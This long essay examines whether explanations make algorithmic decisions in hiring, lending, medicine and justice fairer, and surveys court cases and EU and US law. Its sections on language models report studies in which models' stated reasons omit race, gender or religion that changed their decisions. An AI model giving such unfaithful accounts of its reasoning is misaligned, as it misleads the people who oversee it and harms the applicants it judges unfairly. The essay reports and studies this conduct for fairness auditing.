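Evidence from criminal justice and medicine mostly supports her. When Alikhademi and colleagues trained models to reproduce COMPAS risk labels, logistic regression matched 74.5% of the labels, a neural network 73.8%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, 71.9%. They didn't set out to compare accuracy and made little effort to tune the models, so these small gaps mean little. The pneumonia models are more informative. Researchers in the 1990s project had to give up a good deal of accuracy to get a model they could read, but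 the interpretable model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades later was as accurate as the opaque ones.

The case is weaker for images, speech and ordinary text. A model that reads X-rays takes in thousands of pixels, and a formula that gave each pixel a weight would explain nothing to a doctor.

An interpretable model also solves only the problem of faithfulness. Anyone can see the 3-point deduction in the postcode score, but group B still scores 1.8 points lower.

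### Language models that explain themselves

Employers now use language models to screen CVs. These models are far too complex for people to understand by inspecting them, but they can explain their answers in words, often before they give them. However, a language model generates its stated reasons as it generates any other text, and they may leave out what determined the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues developed a way to check whether a model's explanations show the reasons it used. They change one fact at a time in a question and measure how much the model's answers change. They then count how often its explanations cite each fact. If the explanations are faithful, the most influential facts will be cited most often.

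In one example, researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality but never mentioned gender.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same kind of omission in models newer than GPT-3.5. They gave models real CVs with names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and told them not to discriminate. This instruction worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of a company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by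 up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for words about race and gender, had GPT-4o check them too, and found no mention of either. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It had changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never acknowledged either.

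In models whose internals they could edit, the researchers neutralised the directions in the activations that represented race and gender, much as Cyberey and colleagues' audit varied them. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points, which is good evidence that the models had been using this information even though their explanations didn't mention it.

### Searching for what the reasons leave out

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for other influences. One language model reads a few applications and suggests facts that might affect decisions. A program then creates pairs of applications that differ in one of those facts and gives them to the model under test. The researchers count a fact as an unstated bias if it changes decisions more often than chance would explain and the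 model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Two of the loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first case and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Over 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision had changed.

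The method also found influences that a reviewer might not think to test. A formal tone in the application raised loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two of Google's Gemma models. Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or not, so somebody still has to judge whether each bias they find is unfair. Their method can also miss a fact that the first model doesn't suggest. When they secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 tests, the method detected 34 of the biases. The method is a useful supplement to a reviewer's own guesses, but it doesn't give a complete list of a model's reasons.

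Stating a reason doesn't make it acceptable. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unstated biases than the other models, partly because it talked about race and gender more openly. It mentioned one race-related fact in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions it had no unstated biases, but the researchers say the underlying biases still existed.

Asking for reasons doesn't reliably make decisions fairer. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs left out names but included languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested an applicant's ethnicity and gender. The researchers gave them to 18 models, with and without a request for a short explanation before the verdict. When the models compared CVs in pairs, the average gap between the most and least successful groups was 6.5 percentage points without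 explanations and 7.2 with them. Some models became fairer and others less fair, with no statistically significant pattern.

In that study, the models tended to favour Chinese and white men over Malay and Indian applicants, so the preferences Karvonen and Marks found are not universal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) shows they also change over time. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. An employer that updates its model can't assume an old audit still applies.

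### How much a stated reason is worth

The best evidence in favour of language models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Five other models acted as observers. They saw one of a model's answers, sometimes with its explanation, and predicted its answer to a question that differed in one or two facts. The researchers measured the benefit as:

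(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would add 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the actual figure ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information about how it decides.

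But between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These misleading explanations don't seem to be mainly about hiding prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex or race did not. The benefit also varied by subject, from 43% for questions about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas like the one with the car.

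*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether self-explanations reflect genuine introspection and whether current tests can measure their faithfulness. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and asking it to explain itself can change how well it performs. These problems affect studies on both sides. Mayne and colleagues checked two models for inconsistent answers and found that they accounted for less than half of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

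Their results are compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks. If an applicant's gender changes three decisions in 100, an observer who doesn't know this will still predict the other 97 just as well. An explanation can therefore be informative about how a model weighs experience and qualifications while leaving out a bias that affects thousands of applicants. To find out whether gender made a difference, an employer has to change it and check whether the decision changes.

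## Do explanations and expertise lead people to fairer decisions?

Even a faithful explanation of a biased recommendation changes nothing until somebody acts on it. In lending, hiring, medicine and criminal justice, that person is often an employee who sees the model's advice and makes the final decision. Supporters of explanation expect the employee to notice unfair advice and overrule it.

Researchers who tested this expectation measured three different things. Some asked people whether a system seemed fair, some checked whether people could tell a biased system from a less biased one, and a few compared the decisions people then made about different groups. Results on these measures can differ, since a loan officer may correctly conclude that a model is biased against women and still approve too few of their applications.

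### How explanations change opinions of a system

*On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) describes an online study in which people judged an AI system more favourably the more they knew about it. Schöffer warns that the makers of a bad system could exploit this.

The kind of information matters too. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 people to rate the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. Some saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, which treated being Black as a sign of risk. Others saw predictions from a model trained on data that the researchers had altered to remove most of this effect. Each person judged six defendants, including two for whom the original model would have changed its prediction if they had been of another race. The explanations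 came in four styles:

- how much weight the model gave to each fact;
- how often past defendants with each characteristic had reoffended;
- which changes to this defendant's record would have reversed the prediction;
- what had happened to past defendants with the same record.

People detected some unfairness. On average, they rated the original model as less fair than the altered one, and predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. The last two styles of explanation, which concern the individual case, were better at exposing the race-dependent predictions. The most effective explanation was an explicit statement that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction.

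However, this explanation lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants considered it acceptable or were neutral, and they rated the original model no lower than the altered one. The advantage of this style was statistically significant only when the researchers took people's earlier views into account, so it is less certain than the other results. People can learn from an explanation that a model uses race, but they judge whether that is fair by the standards they already hold.

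Some participants also mistook simplicity for fairness. One wrote that the reason for a prediction was "so basic (no prior offenses) that it has to be fair". Dodge and colleagues asked people only to rate predictions, so their study can't show whether anyone would have made fairer decisions.

### Overruling more advice, but no more accurately

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer (also spelled Schöffer), De-Arteaga and Kühl measured decisions by asking 600 lay people to read 14 short biographies and judge whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same AI recommendations, eight of which were right. The six mistakes all followed gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

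One group saw no explanations. The other two each saw the words that had most influenced a different AI model. One model used words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". Both sets of explanations were accurate, and both models made the same recommendations.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
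|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Average fairness rating (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap between women and men in how often participants took a professor for a teacher | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people shown explanations with gendered words thought the AI less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those shown job-related words. All three groups overruled more bad recommendations than good ones, but neither kind of explanation made people better at telling them apart, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. The gap between women and men halved because participants classified more women as professors, whether or not they were, and mistook more male professors for teachers.

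This is fairer by the usual measure of error rates, but it isn't what supporters of explanation hope for. Suppose an explanation makes a loan officer suspicious of the lender's model, and she approves some of the group B applicants it refused, though she can't tell which of them will repay. She will narrow the gap in approval rates, but most of the extra loans will be bad, just as if she had picked the applicants at random.

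The explanations with job-related words are more worrying because they made stereotyped advice look reasonable. People therefore corrected fewer of the mistakes that favoured men, and the gap between women and men widened. A company could get its staff to accept biased recommendations this way using only true explanations.

In a study by Schoeffer and colleagues, people who rated the AI least fair overruled 52% of its recommendations on average, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest. The ratio of good corrections to bad ones did not depend on the rating. This is good evidence that a lower opinion of a system doesn't make people better at finding its mistakes. The AI was wrong in six of 14 cases, all in the stereotyped direction, so the size of these effects may not carry over to better systems.

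### When the bias comes through a proxy

Explanations that mention gender give people a hint that a model may be biased. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the hint is less obvious. They asked 350 people in the US to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model they had deliberately made biased. It predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, and attending a women's college counted against an applicant in the model's predictions.

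Each person judged ten applicants. The researchers then told everyone that the model accepted women at less than 80% of the rate for men. Some people had been shown the applicants' universities, and the researchers also told some of this group which universities were mostly attended by women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| What people received | Gender in the profile | University in the profile |
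|---|---|---|
| Explanations, compared with none | More people noticed unfairness, but decisions became less fair | No more people noticed, and decisions became less fair |
| Facts about the bias, without explanations | No significant change | More people noticed if they also learned about the colleges, but decisions did not become fairer |
| Facts about the bias, with explanations | People accepted more women, but the ratio of women to men accepted did not change significantly | More people noticed, and decisions became fairer |

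The result in the first row is the most damaging to the case for explanation. People who could see that the model counted being a woman against an applicant, and who called this unfair, still accepted fewer women than people who saw no explanation. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who had seen explanations kept making less fair decisions after they lost access to the AI.

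Explanations also made people's predictions more accurate. The researchers had assigned genders to real borrowers so that those labelled women were less likely to have repaid, which meant that anyone who followed the model's bias would be right more often. A lender who checked only accuracy would therefore have considered the explanations a success.

The bottom right of the table somewhat supports combining explanation with domain knowledge. People needed to know that the model was biased, understand roughly how a proxy works, and see how the model assessed each applicant. Someone who knew only that certain colleges were women's colleges could suspect the model of bias but didn't know which predictions to change.

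The evidence for this combination is weaker than the evidence that explanations alone did harm. Every group received the facts about bias between the two rounds, so practice and the survey after the first round, which asked about fairness between genders, may also have contributed to the improvement. Part of the improvement also made up for the harm that explanations had done in the first round.

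### A warning about bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of explanation, which told people how biased the AI was. They recruited 48 non-experts in the US, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to a series of candidates.

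The candidates' criminal records came from the COMPAS data. The researchers gave each record to a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, so that the groups no longer differed in their criminal histories. Half of the candidates in every condition had gone on to reoffend. Each participant worked in three conditions, in an order that varied from person to person:

1. They decided without help.
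2. They saw an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole.
3. They saw a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. It showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and how much each fact about a candidate contributed to it.

The researchers calculated each participant's accuracy for men and for women and took the absolute difference. They did the same for Black and white candidates. The last column below shows the average gap that chance alone would produce if people were right 60% of the time for every group. That column isn't from the study.

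| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60.2% | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 59.4% | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Seven of the ten fairness measures differed significantly between conditions after a strict statistical correction. These included the gaps in how often people denied parole and how often they wrongly denied it. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts led people to deliberately make fairer decisions, but say the reason is unclear.

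A simpler explanation is the number of decisions each person made. In the first condition, each person judged four men and four women, so a single lucky guess could change the gap by 25 points. In the third, each person judged 16 of each, and luck mostly evened out. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found that this effect was not significant. But the measured gaps are very close to what chance would produce, so they are weak evidence of any change in people's behaviour. The gap between men and women also fell about as much as the gap between races, although the charts contained no information about sex.

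Overall accuracy did not change, but the average share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% without AI to 53% with advice and 63% with the charts. This rise is also hard to interpret. Half the candidates reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time must be right in more than half of their denials taken together. The 45% figure can be lower because it averages each person's rate, and some of those rates probably rest on one or two denials.

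Comparing equal numbers of decisions would be fairer, but the advice itself would still be a problem. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that the AI advised granting parole as often as denying it for each type of candidate. Its advice was therefore right half the time and favoured no group. They also generated the charts at random, so a large bias on a chart was no evidence that the recommendation beside it was wrong. This let the researchers control what people saw, but nobody in the study could have used a chart to correct a real bias.

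At most, the study could show that a reminder about bias makes people more careful. Daish and colleagues argue that varying the order of the conditions rules out mere awareness of bias as the cause, but a chart can remind people of bias every time it appears, whichever condition comes first. People also agreed with the AI almost as often with the charts (57%) as without them (59%), and they found the system harder to use with the charts.

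### Recruiters with a better assistant

The participants in all these experiments were amateurs, so the results may not apply to professionals. The studies of professionals below measured how accurate their decisions were or how much advice influenced them. These studies didn't measure fairness between groups, but they do show whether professionals can tell good advice from bad, which professionals would need to do to correct a biased model.

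For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to each review 44 applications for a job that required mathematical ability and choose people to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each person was at maths. Some recruiters worked alone. The rest had an AI assistant that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how accurate it was.

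Recruiters whose assistant was 85% accurate did worse than those whose assistant was 75% accurate on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua argues that people with good assistants stop paying attention. Recruiters with the less accurate assistant spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 20 seconds for recruiters who worked alone.

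Only weak evidence supports the common claim that this result shows blind trust. The difference in the combined score was only just statistically significant. Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker assistant and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. Recruiters with the better assistant also spent about as long on each application as those with no assistant.

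Collins points out that if the recruiters had simply accepted everything the better assistant recommended, they would have been right 85% of the time. A short formula makes the problem clearer. Let a be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, f the share of right recommendations that people follow, and o the share of wrong ones that they overrule. Then:

final accuracy = a × f + (1 − a) × o

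For the better assistant, 0.744 = 0.85f + 0.15o, where f is the share of right recommendations the recruiters followed and o is the share of wrong ones they overruled. If they overruled every wrong recommendation (o = 1), f was 0.70. If they overruled none (o = 0), f was 0.875. The recruiters therefore under-relied on the assistant, rejecting between one in eight and three in ten of its right recommendations. They may also have over-relied on it by following wrong ones.

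Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Collins notes that the descriptions of the two assistants also differed in wording (one had performed "very well", the other only "well"), so the words may have mattered more than the percentages. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% when they believed it was 60% accurate.

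### Doctors with explained advice

Dell'Acqua didn't test explanations, but several medical studies have. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients. An AI suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which facts had most affected the suggestion didn't increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to whether the explanations changed what they prescribed. A hospital will therefore learn little about the effect of explanations by asking its doctors whether they help.

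A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. With a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI, they were right 88.5% of the time, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these compared types of explanation by how well 118 non-experts understood, trusted and liked them.

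*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explained advice made diagnoses more accurate, but all the advice in that study was correct. In the formula, a = 1, so accuracy is the share of advice that doctors follow, and anything that makes them follow advice more often will appear to improve their judgement. The paper acknowledges that the same explanations might also have led doctors to accept wrong advice.

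### When experience helps

Experience made some recruiters more independent of the AI. Dell'Acqua compared recruiters who said they had considerable recruiting experience with those who did not. The table shows how many percentage points each AI assistant added to each group's accuracy.

| Recruiters | 75% assistant | 85% assistant | Nearly perfect assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 0.4 | 2.5 | 16.8 |
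| More experienced | 3.1 | 1.0 | 10.9 |

Experienced recruiters gained more from the weakest assistant and less from the other two. Dell'Acqua argues that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is poor and does harm when it is nearly always right. That is plausible, but the groups were so small that chance could account for each of these differences. The intensive care doctors' clinical experience had no detectable relationship with how they responded to the AI.

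So experience may make people trust AI less in general without showing them which advice to distrust. To recognize bad advice, they need knowledge relevant to the particular mistake. The doctors on the pneumonia project could tell which rule was dangerous because they knew that hospitals sent asthma patients to intensive care. The people who learned which colleges were for women also had relevant knowledge, but they needed an explanation of each prediction to use it.

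The pneumonia doctors also had an easier job than the recruiters. They examined one rule that applied to every patient, at a meeting where they could discuss it with the developers. The recruiters had about an hour for 44 applicants and saw each recommendation separately. Unfair treatment that shows up only as a pattern across many people is hard even for experts to see one case at a time. A loan officer who knows her district may therefore do more to make lending fair by reviewing the model's rules and results before the lender uses it than by checking its refusals one by one.

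## Who must prove what when a system is opaque?

When someone complains about a system that outsiders can't follow, a court has to rule for one side even if nobody can show how the system treated that person. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally falls on the person who complains, so an institution can benefit from opacity, because people can prove less against a system they know less about. European courts have dealt with this mainly by shifting the burden to the institution.

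### The pay system nobody could follow

The leading case, from 1989, concerned pay rather than AI. The Danish company Danfoss paid its staff individual supplements to their basic pay, partly for "mobility", training and length of service. A trade union brought a claim for two women and showed that men in their wage groups earned more on average. But a woman at Danfoss had no way to find out why she earned less than a man doing the same work, so the union couldn't explain the difference.

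A Danish arbitration board asked the European Court of Justice who had to prove what. The Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR) summarises the answer in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*. If a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. The court reasoned that an employee can establish only an average for such a system, so requiring more would leave her without effective legal protection.

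The women could therefore start their case with a simple output test. Danfoss couldn't win by pointing out that nobody had found a discriminatory reason, so in practice it would have to disclose how it set pay. The court accepted one premise of the evidential form of the claim, that people can't check reasons they can't see. It concluded that the owner of an opaque system should lose if doubt remains about whether the system is fair, without concluding that the system is unfair.

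EU directives on race and sex discrimination now contain a more general version of this rule, which also covers services such as credit. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove there was none. An applicant from group B could establish such facts without explaining the lender's model, but she would need evidence such as the approval rates of 60% and 30%, which her refusal letter doesn't contain. In the Danfoss case, a union had compiled the pay figures.

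A claimant would also have to show that the people in her figures were comparable. Stephanie Villalba, a senior manager at the bank Merrill Lynch, asked for the pay of everyone in its top two grades, between 119 and 178 people depending on the year. She argued that the bank's pay system was opaque and that these figures would shift the burden of proof. In *Villalba v. Merrill Lynch & Co Inc & Ors* (2004), the British Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the refusal of her request because she hadn't shown that people in those grades did similar work or work of equal value. So even the right to test outputs can depend on domain knowledge, in this case knowledge of the work that more than 100 colleagues did.

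The burden of proof can shift even when a system isn't completely opaque. In a later case comparing speech therapists, who were nearly all women, with pharmacists, who were mostly men, the European court held that significant statistics could shift the burden if the two jobs were of equal value. The case digest *Discrimination – Shifting Burden of Proof* gives the same reason as in Danfoss, which is that workers would otherwise have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

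### Why one kind of claim needs reasons and the other needs results

European law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. US lawyers call roughly the same things disparate treatment and disparate impact.

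If the lender took points off for belonging to group B, it would be directly discriminating against everyone who lost points, even if it approved both groups at the same rate. To prove this, a claimant has to show the reason for her treatment. The lender's postcode score lowers group B's average without using group membership. That could still be indirect discrimination, and a claimant can show the disadvantage from the results. Reasons matter only at the next stage, when the lender has to justify using postcodes.

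The court in Danfoss went through the company's criteria one by one and asked whether an employer could justify each of them if it systematically disadvantaged women:

| Criterion for extra pay | Can the employer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Mobility, meaning willingness to work varying hours in varying places | Yes, if it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Mobility, meaning the quality of the work | No |
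| Training | Yes, if it matters for the employee's specific tasks |
| Length of service | Yes, with no special justification |

For the second row, the judges thought it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse than men's. If a reward for quality always favoured men, the employer must therefore be misusing it. In this situation, the results alone are enough to reject the employer's reasons, even if nobody outside the company has seen them.

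The other rows depend on knowledge of working life. The judges assumed that women with family duties were less able to work flexible hours, and that people generally do a job better the longer they have done it. The second assumption is doubtful for many jobs, and in the 2006 Cadman case the court let workers demand a justification if they could raise serious doubts about it.

The same problem arises with the debt model and the postcode model, which had identical results for group B. A claim against either model would start from the same figures, and the lender could defend both equally well by citing their accuracy. To tell them apart, a judge would have to decide whether living in a certain district is an acceptable reason to refuse someone a loan.

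### Can a lender clear itself with an explanation?

Suppose the burden of proof has shifted to the lender, which runs SHAP or LIME on its black-box model. The software reports that group membership had no influence, and the lender offers this result as proof. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022) compare the output of such methods with the definitions in European discrimination law. They find the methods useful but conclude that nobody should rely on them as the only guarantee that a model is fair.

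A lender accused of direct discrimination has to prove that a reason played no part in its decision. Post hoc explanations aren't always faithful to the model, so they may leave out a reason it used. If the claim is of indirect discrimination, an explanation from SHAP or LIME may be accurate and still not help the lender, as with the postcode score.

Such explanations are more useful to the claimant than to the lender. If an explanation shows that race lowered her score, that suggests discrimination and may be enough to make the lender answer. She can use a method that misses some biases because she needs to find only one, whereas the lender needs a method that misses none. The lender would do better to offer an interpretable model, or paired test results with a justification for each input that disadvantages group B.

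### A fraud detector the court could not check

Unlike the claimants in Danfoss, who had averages, those before The Hague District Court (2020) had almost no figures about the system they were challenging. That system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), let Dutch authorities link government records in 17 broad categories to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less common signs, and flagged anyone above a cutoff. Nobody had to tell people that they had been flagged, although a report about them could stay on a register for two years.

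Civil rights groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. They argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods, because inspectors who look only in "problem districts" will find more fraud there and then consider those districts more suspect. The government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in such districts. It described the model as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose it or its warning signs, saying that people might change their behaviour to avoid detection.

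The court therefore couldn't check even the government's description of its own system. It accepted that fighting fraud was important and that using risk profiles wasn't unlawful in itself. But it saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, and it couldn't assess whether the government had dealt with that risk. An official checked the flagged cases for mistakes, but the court thought this insufficient because the way officials made the final selection was also secret.

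The judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, describes the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

The court did not find that SyRI discriminated, though people sometimes cite the case as proof that it did. The government lost because it had to justify interfering with people's privacy and had withheld the evidence it needed to do so. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to the evidential form of the claim, because the court couldn't tell whether the system was biased without insight into it. But the judges objected to the lack of insight "or at least" the lack of other legal safeguards to make up for it. An independent body that could inspect the model in private might therefore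 have been enough, much as Lazar suggests for cases where openness would help people cheat.

The court's reasoning also applies mainly to secrecy. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree, the government could have explained it quickly, whereas fully disclosing a neural network might not have been enough to explain it.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

In another case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation of her own score, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. Dun & Bradstreet said that anything further was a trade secret.

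The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people subject to fully automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". The court derived this from the GDPR right to contest such decisions, which people can't use properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. The court's reasoning is close to Buijsman's argument and to the moral case for a right to reasons, but it rests on the text and aims of a statute.

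The court then said what the explanation must contain:

- It must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in plain and concise language. Reasons that a second program made up afterwards would therefore not be enough, however sensible they were.
- A complex formula doesn't count, and neither does a detailed list of every step, because most people couldn't understand them.
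- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.
- For a credit score, it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The last point allows counterfactual explanations, so a lender could meet the duty without understanding how its black box works. The lender could also pick the counterfactuals that suit it, like the bank that Martens and colleagues imagine.

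An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. She could have used the list to check whether the company applied the same rule to everyone. The European court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep a general rule that trade secrets come first. The ruling protects people from companies that simply claim secrecy, but it still leaves officials to compare many customers, as they did in the Apple Card investigation.

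The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies can't easily escape it by dividing the work between them. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, described in Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the court held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have to rely on a different right.

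### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that score people for credit, select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Three of its articles concern explanation most directly:

- *Article 13* requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.
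- *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. Under Article 26, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- *Article 86* lets a person who is significantly harmed by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

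Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a refusal by a loan officer who used a score. But it requires an explanation of the system's role, not of how the model weighed each fact. Article 13 mostly requires an explanation of the system's design, along with some results from tests of its outputs. Article 14 depends on people with domain knowledge noticing bad advice, which participants in the experiments on AI advice often failed to do. The Act doesn't adopt any one view of the dispute or require interpretable models.

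Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 also applies only to high-risk systems, so someone refused credit or a job can hardly rely on it before the end of 2027. Until then, the GDPR is their best route to an explanation.

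The Act also has no rule shifting the burden of proof in discrimination cases, so she would still need the older directives for that. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* raises a more basic doubt about whether there is reliable evidence that explanations of outputs suit the purpose these laws give them.

### Reasons without results in American credit law

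US lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to state its principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, however, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. A lender can therefore give "length of employment" as a reason without telling the mother in Buijsman's example how the model treated her six months at home.

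In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator in charge of these rules, issued a circular about complex algorithms. According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the message was that lenders who use AI have the same duty as everyone else. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal removed an explicit warning that complexity is no excuse, but the duty remains. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, points out in a 2025 article that the statute, the regulations and the official interpretations stayed the same.

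The rules for claims based on unequal results have changed much more. Regulation B referred to an "effects test" from 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under that test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if its practice had a discriminatory effect that the lender couldn't justify. The CFPB removed the test in a final rule issued in April 2026. According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the agency argues that the credit statute lacks the wording on unequal results found in some other anti-discrimination laws.

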